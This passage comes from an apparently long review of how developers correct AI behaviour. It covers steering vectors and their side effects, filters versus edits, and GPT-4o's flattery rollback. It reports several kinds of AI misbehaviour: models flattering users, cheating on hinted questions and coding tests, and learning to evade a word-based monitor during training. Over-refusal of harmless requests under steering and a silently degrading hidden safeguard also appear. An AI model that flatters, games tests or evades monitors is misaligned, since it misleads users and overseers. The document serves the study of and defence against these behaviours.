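| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The added refusals of safe requests are easy to understand. The loss of knowledge and maths skill is more surprising, because the model never refused a question in those tests. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it became more likely to choose answer C.

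O'Brien and colleagues also forced up a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. General ability fell at least as much as it had with the refusal feature, and the model generated the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the damage probably comes from forcing any feature to a high value all the time, rather than from a conflict between safety and ability inside the model. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 did similar damage. The researchers suggest steering only when a classifier flags the prompt, which would spare most users the side effects but make the fix depend on a filter.

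### An audit of preventative steering

Preventative steering adds its vector only during training, so the finished model runs without it. Researchers had recommended the method because it preserved MMLU scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) asked whether it also preserved refusal.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on data that taught either flattery or hallucination (making things up). During training, they added the matching persona vector at strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3. They then tested each model for the trait, for coherence, on MMLU, and on three safety benchmarks. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded at strengths 0 and 3.

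| Model | Hallucination data, HarmBench | Flattery data, HarmBench | Flattery data, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

On the hallucination data, steering cut attack success by 39 to 85 points. It was much less effective at its purpose of reducing hallucination, since all three models still scored at least 70% for hallucination at full strength. Most of the safety change came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. Scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how far an answer helps with a harmful request, fell in the same way. The XSTest results matched only in part, because on its unsafe prompts the smaller Qwen model still complied about 25% to 30% of the time and the larger one 37% to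 43%, even where scores on the other two benchmarks were close to zero.

This side effect was welcome but unintended. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of HarmBench requests after training on the hallucination data and 8% after training on the flattery data, so the hallucination data itself had apparently done much of the damage to refusal. Tang and colleagues think steering may mostly have counteracted that damage. A model that learns to make things up also learns to answer when it should decline, and the hallucination vector may include some of that general willingness to answer. If so, adding the vector during training would mean the weights didn't need to learn it.

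With flattery, steering reduced the trait more but shifted safety only a little, and the direction depended on the benchmark. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench score ended where it began, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest rose by 17 points.

MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the strength varied, and coherence stayed flat or improved slightly. In Phi-3 Mini, by contrast, more refusal came with a large loss of ability. One reason for the difference may be that this method doesn't apply a constant push. Another may be that Tang and colleagues were partly restoring refusals that training had removed, which may be easier than adding new ones.

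Each of the audit's results comes from a single training run, and the researchers varied the strength in coarse steps and give no confidence intervals. If they used all 400 HarmBench requests, successful attacks on Llama rose from about 33 to 48 after flattery training, which could be chance, though a drop from 91% to 6% could not. On Llama, attack success fell to a minimum of 14.5% at strength 2.25 and then rose again. For the larger Qwen model, the researchers scaled up the layer choice from the smaller one without checking that it worked well. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the model.

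They also subtracted the same vectors at run time, which brought both traits below 6%. But they did this to the original models, which had never trained on the bad data, so the figures don't show which method is better. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they steered Llama against hallucination, which lowered it to 40% at full strength.

### Can developers predict side effects?

A developer would rather know about these problems before applying a vector. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured how common they are. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours, from conciseness to harmful-intent detection. About 50 of the vectors worked in each of three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). They applied each working vector at five strengths, generated about 128,000 answers per model, and had another language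 model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 for every behaviour steered. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest was over one point, when steering Gemma-3-4B towards clearer explanations of policy also made it show much more initiative. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which a vector made the model either more elaborate or terser overall. So a vector meant to improve explanations will often also increase initiative, examples and scaffolding.

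The similarity between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of how steering towards one trait will affect the other. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector is applied, but the side effects differ. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits where steering towards each affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Even the best similarity measure explained no more than 23% of the variation in side effects.

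Ong and colleagues therefore treat the two behaviours differently. They collect one to two thousand ordinary answers per model, without steering, and learn two things from them. A matrix $W$ predicts how activations at the steered layer carry through to a layer a little later, and a probe $r_j$ at that later layer detects behaviour $j$. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

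$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j$$

If this is positive, steering should strengthen behaviour $j$. Swapping the two behaviours gives a different number, as it should.

For the tenth of side effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at predicting size. A simpler rule, that some behaviours change a lot whatever one steers, predicted size better, but it requires measurements from many earlier interventions. Alder can use the forecasts to choose which behaviours to test first, but they can't replace the tests because they get at least one direction in five wrong.

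The study also found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal, which contradicts the explanation that safety effects come from overlap with that direction. The two results may differ because of the models and measurements used. The check on refusal used Gemma-3-4B, and Li and colleagues found a relationship in every model except their smallest, which has 3 billion weights. They also measured success under jailbreak attacks, while Ong and colleagues scored how models handled ordinary and borderline requests. Until someone repeats both measurements on the same large models, high overlap is a reason for concern, but low overlap isn't evidence that a vector is safe.

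A second judge model's scores agreed closely with the first's, but when a person rated 15 of the behaviours, agreement met the researchers' own standard on only four.

### What a battery of tests should include

Generating 128,000 answers after every correction is impractical, so it makes sense to run quick checks each time and slower ones before release. After each weight edit, Alder could measure perplexity and the size of the edited matrix, which give early warning of a collapse. It could also re-ask the model about a sample of earlier corrections and neighbouring facts, and grade the answers it generates. These checks would not reveal a change in refusal behaviour, which can be large even when MMLU scores and coherence barely change.

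Before release, Alder should therefore run several safety benchmarks, both with and without attackers who adapt, and count how often the model refuses harmless requests. Tests of ability should include long written answers, since multiple-choice scores can hide damage. The forecasts could help Alder choose other behaviours to test, as could a list of behaviours that tend to change no matter which one is steered.

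These tests have to run on the system that users will get. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took steering vectors from models given insecure fine-tuning in a narrow area and added them to other models. The steered models misbehaved more broadly than the fine-tuned ones, and sometimes gave fluent harmful answers where the fine-tuned ones refused. Vectors from secure fine-tuning had no comparable effect. Testing the stored weights would miss these failures because steering leaves the weights unchanged. For the same reason, the tests have to be repeated whenever the steering strength or layer changes.

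Good controls make the results easier to interpret. Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much damage any change of that size would do, and steering with an unrelated feature, like the one for philosophy, shows whether a side effect is specific to the behaviour. If the fix involves training, the comparison should be with a model that had the same training without the fix. Otherwise Alder might attribute effects of the training data, good or bad, to steering.

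With this many measurements, some will change by chance. If Alder ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get at least one false alarm about 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$). Before testing, it should decide how large a change would stop a release, and it should repeat the training run and the test before acting on a small change.

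## How do the fixes compare on the same failure and in deployed systems?

Alder can learn from thorough testing whether one fix works and what it breaks, but to choose between an edit and a filter, Alder would need to test both on the same failure. Few studies have done this. Researchers who work on edits mostly compare them with other edits, and companies that build filters mostly compare them with their own earlier filters. In one exception, Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers stopped somewhat more harmful answers than a probe did.

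### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Edits and filters should be tested against people who have the same access to the model. A filter can't stop anyone who has the weights, because they can run the model without it. If people can only type questions, both fixes can be judged by the answers users receive.

A fair comparison also requires that the two fixes do the same amount of harm to ordinary users. Suppose a filter stops 90% of failures and blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges, while an edit stops 97% and spoils 3%. The edit isn't necessarily better, because the filter might stop 99% of failures if its threshold were lowered until it also blocked 3% of harmless exchanges. The count for an edit should include harmless requests that the model answers worse than before, as well as those it refuses.

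Costs are harder to compare because most of an edit's cost comes at the start, while a filter adds a cost to every answer. If finding and testing an edit costs \$20,000 and a filter adds \$0.0001 per exchange (both figures are made up), the edit becomes cheaper after 200 million exchanges. However, Alder would have to pay for a new edit for each new model, but could probably keep most of the filter.

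Finally, attackers should know which fix they face and have the same number of attempts against each. Replaying attacks designed to fool a filter is a poor test of an edit.

### Prompts and filters against unlearning

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared simple prompts and filters with fine-tuning on three unlearning benchmarks. They assumed that users could reach the model only through the company's interface and wouldn't try to get around the safeguards. This is a mild test, but most of the benchmarks rested on much the same assumptions, since they examined only the model's outputs.

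Telling Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never heard of the Harry Potter books halved the familiarity it showed when questioned about them, and fine-tuning reduced it further. The instruction also cut the model's score on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, while the fine-tuned model scored 55.7%. One added sentence can therefore have large side effects, although a score below the 25% expected from guessing suggests that the instruction also interfered with how the answers were read.

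On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the instruction had no effect but output filters worked well. One filter asked GPT-4 whether each answer contained information about a forgotten author. It stopped 92% to 98% of the answers it should have stopped, and the system still answered more than 99% of the other questions correctly. When Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, did the filtering with ten authors to forget, the system answered only 10% of the other questions correctly. A plain search for the authors' names did about as well as GPT-4, because nearly every question in TOFU names its author. Thaker and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the benchmark. A name search would miss questions that refer to an author without naming them.

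The third benchmark was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. An output filter can't do much with a one-letter answer, so the researchers filtered the questions instead. Llama-2-7B judged whether each question would suit a general college exam. If it judged that a question wouldn't, the system prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table compares this filter with RMU, which redirects activations, and SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the unwanted material. A good fix should lower the scores in the first two columns and leave the others unchanged.

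| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | Virology | Computer security | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.7% | 44.0% | 52.4% | 65.0% | 58.1% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 52.0% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 45.0% | 57.1% |
| Instruction | 48.7% | 39.8% | 41.6% | 66.0% | 46.1% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 48.2% | 64.0% | 56.6% |

The filter was clearly better than SSD, since it suppressed about as much and damaged far less. The comparison with RMU is closer. RMU removed 84% of the above-chance score on hazardous biology, and the filter removed 42%. But RMU also removed 97% of the above-chance score on ordinary virology, which is supposed to be preserved under the benchmark, while the filter removed 15%. This damage barely changes the overall MMLU score because virology is such a small part of the test.

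These results make filters look better than they are in one respect because, as Yoon and colleagues note, WMDP measures only whether a method suppresses the answers. But the filter tested was an old, small model with a short prompt, and a purpose-built classifier should do better.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of what happens when people carry out research ideas proposed by humans and by AI, includes a later comparison on WMDP. A system of four GPT-4 sessions, which divided up the work of answering, deflecting and filtering, lowered scores on all three hazardous subjects to between 24.6% and 27.2%, about the level of guessing. The MMLU score fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. RMU did well on biology but barely lowered the cybersecurity score (from 49.5% to 48.3%), which is odd given how much that score changed in the 2024 table. This is weak evidence that filtering works better,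 and running several sessions for each question costs far more than running an edited model. Neither comparison included attackers who adapted to the fix.

### Safety checkers and concept erasure in image generators

Image generators offer a cleaner comparison because developers have used both kinds of fix against the same unwanted images. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a safety checker, an output filter that turns each image into a vector and compares it with stored vectors for 17 unwanted concepts. If the image is too similar to any of them, the filter replaces it with a black square. Rando and colleagues found in 2022 that the checker covered only sexual content, so violent images passed. Anyone could also switch it off, because it ran on the user's own computer.

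Concept erasure changes the generator's weights instead. Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting with noise and repeatedly predicting which part of it to remove. Let $\epsilon_0(x_t, c)$ be the original model's prediction for a noisy image $x_t$ when the prompt mentions concept $c$, and $\epsilon_0(x_t)$ its prediction without a prompt. A method that Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023 trains the model to predict

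$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) = \epsilon_0(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t, c) - \epsilon_0(x_t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what the concept adds to the prediction, and the minus sign makes the model move away from it. This resembles steering with a negative strength, except that training stores the result in the weights. To erase an artist's style only when the prompt names the artist, the researchers train the layers where the prompt enters. They train the other layers to erase nudity, which can appear even when nobody asks for it.

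A model with a concept erased keeps that protection when someone copies the file. The checker examines the picture, so it doesn't depend on how the user worded the prompt. It also leaves every picture it doesn't block unchanged, whereas *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara and colleagues, 2025) found that erasing one concept can spoil pictures of similar or related ones. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon and colleagues, 2024) compared erasure methods on 33 concepts, with tests that included other languages and deliberate attacks, and found that no method was best on every measure.

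Stability AI also filtered the training data. For version 2.0 it removed adult images so aggressively that it also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made the whole model worse at drawing people. It relaxed the filter for version 2.1, which followed within two weeks. By contrast, when an output filter wrongly replaces a picture with a black square, the mistake affects only that picture.

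### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In June 2026, Anthropic planned to use internal interventions in Claude Fable 5, a product with a very large number of users, without telling users when. The safeguards covered requests about building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. Unlike the model's other new safeguards, they would not openly pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and safeguards, as saying that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They would make Fable 5 less effective through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (LoRA, for example).

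Anthropic expected the steering to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The steering needed a detector to select those requests, as a filter does, so the detector's errors would have affected it too.

Anthropic worried that its model would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic hid the safeguard so it could launch sooner with very few false positives. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower.

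The critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, called a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". It considered Anthropic entitled to run its visible filters, even if they were frustrating. But it said that hiding only the safeguard that affected potential competitors made that safeguard look like a way to protect the company's lead, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier there too.

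Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. It began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. Developers using the API instead get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they opt in to the fallback (Anthropic, 2026). The changelog in the revised system card notes that the card's concerns about the model's own welfare relate to the earlier version of the safeguard. Interconnects credited Anthropic with a quick change but said it did not fully repair the lost trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

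Anthropic's argument about false positives is reasonable but incomplete, because a user who triggers a hidden safeguard by mistake can't tell. If a safeguard triggered on 0.03% of 10 million daily requests, it would affect 3,000 of them. If a tenth of those were mistakes, 300 requests a day would get worse answers without the users knowing they had something to complain about. Biologists complained loudly about Fable 5's visible biology filter. With a hidden safeguard, the developer loses most of that feedback and has to rely on its own estimate of how often the safeguard is wrong.

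Hidden steering also makes other people's tests hard to interpret. Someone measuring Fable 5's skill at designing AI chips couldn't have distinguished a weakness in the model from the effect of the safeguard. People found out about the steering because Anthropic disclosed the plan in its 319-page system card. Another company could do the same without disclosing it, and outsiders would find it very hard to notice a small loss of quality in 0.03% of requests. Anthropic has published no measurements of how well the hidden version worked, so we can't tell from this episode whether steering or fallback is more accurate.

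### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI corrected one failure in three ways after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

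The instruction was the fastest fix, but it left the flattering model in place. The rollback reliably removed the failure because OpenAI still had a model without it, but rolling back also discarded whatever the update had improved. Neither fix required OpenAI to know which part of the model caused the flattery. An output filter would have been a poor fit because flattery is a matter of degree and can run through an entire answer.

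OpenAI traced the cause to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but no test required before release measured flattery. OpenAI said it would add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

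OpenAI then made the change to training with GPT-5. According to the model's August 2025 system card, OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's test, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early measurements of real use, flattery was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users. The models differed in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole drop.

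AI agents may help find such corrections faster. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that developed training methods against ten common failures, including flattery. The agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a test with longer conversations.

### Training a model not to cheat

Models also learn to cheat when cheating earns a reward. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks transcripts by hand in its published capability evaluations. In November 2026, TIME reported on a new training method to discourage cheating (Booth 2026, *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*). Several similar methods appeared that autumn.

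The developers of one of them, PEARL, tested whether its correction survived further training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen E, the models picked the hinted answer even though it was wrong. The researchers then tried several ways of removing this behavior.

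PEARL builds on Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the opening words of an answer. It works as follows:

1. Collect answers in which the model cheats, and cut each one off at a random point.
2. Have the current model continue several times from that point, and also answer the question from the beginning.
3. Give each continuation a reward $r$ of 1 for the right answer and $-1$ for the hinted one.
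4. Train on the continuations only, and compare each with others that started from the same point.

The strength of the push for or against a continuation is

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one of four continuations recovers and three cheat, the average is $-0.5$, and the successful one gets a push of about 1.7 while the others get $-0.6$. Comparing continuations within each group keeps easy starts, where the model already behaves, from drowning out the hard ones. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples gave the model a written correction to copy. PEARL makes the model find its own way back.

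The table shows how often each model answered correctly despite a misleading hint, and how often the hint made it abandon a correct answer it gave without the hint. GRPO is the standard reinforcement learning method that PEARL extends.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B, right | GPT-OSS-20B, cheats | Qwen3-4B, right | Qwen3-4B, cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 26.1% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
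| Trained to cheat | 14.0% | 70.3% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 51.1% | 5.9% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 31.8% | 44.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Recovery examples | 48.5% | 8.4% | 44.8% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 50.8% | 6.6% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| PEARL | 55.4% | 2.0% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Gradient ascent reduced cheating the most in Qwen3-4B, but the model almost stopped giving right answers whenever a hint was present. PEARL did well on both cheating and accuracy, though its lead over ordinary fine-tuning is modest. GPT-OSS-20B got a little over half of the 200 test questions right without a hint, so 2.0% is about two questions and 5.9% is about seven.

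To test durability, the researchers trained the corrected models further, either on the data from which they had learned to cheat or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Cheating returned least after PEARL in most settings, but ordinary fine-tuning was better at preventing its return when they retrained Qwen3-4B on a large amount of cheating data. PEARL had a clearer advantage on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. No particular hint triggered that behaviour, and the researchers couldn't write examples aimed at it.

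This kind of cheating may differ from what happens in practice. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of methods against cheating, avoids misleading hints because a model that follows one may be confused about what the user wants. The benchmark always rewards right answers, so that cheating is a clear choice.

A developer could instead penalise whatever a monitor catches during training, but the model may then cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Ward and colleagues found with their arithmetic puzzles. They compared their method, which confines cheating to removable neurons, with inoculation prompting, which requires no monitor during training. In inoculation prompting, as Anthropic describes it, the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour, and the developer removes the request afterwards. Inoculation reduced cheating on the puzzles but didn't eliminate it when every prompt allowed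 cheating. When only half of the prompts did, it matched the removable-neuron method. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used small models and simple monitors.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports another method that doesn't need to detect cheating. Adding a penalty to the training objective cut cheating on coding tasks from 49.8% to almost zero while keeping most of the gains in accuracy. But the test counted only wrong solutions that came with their own check and passed it, so it would have missed a model that had switched to another way of cheating.

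How long a detector lasts under this pressure may depend on what it reads. *hacktrace* (2026) compared a detector that reads the model's internal states with one that counts words in the code, using each as a penalty during training. At first the word-based detector separated cheating from honest code with an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. By step 240 its AUC had fallen to 0.14, worse than guessing, because the model had largely stopped writing the comments that revealed the cheating. Cheating was back to 46% of the solutions that passed the tests. The internal detector, which had played no part in that training run, still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions.

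When the researchers used the internal detector as a strong penalty, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. Weak penalties didn't work. A developer who trains against one detector would benefit from keeping another out of training, because a detector that the model has learned to avoid can no longer show whether the cheating has stopped.
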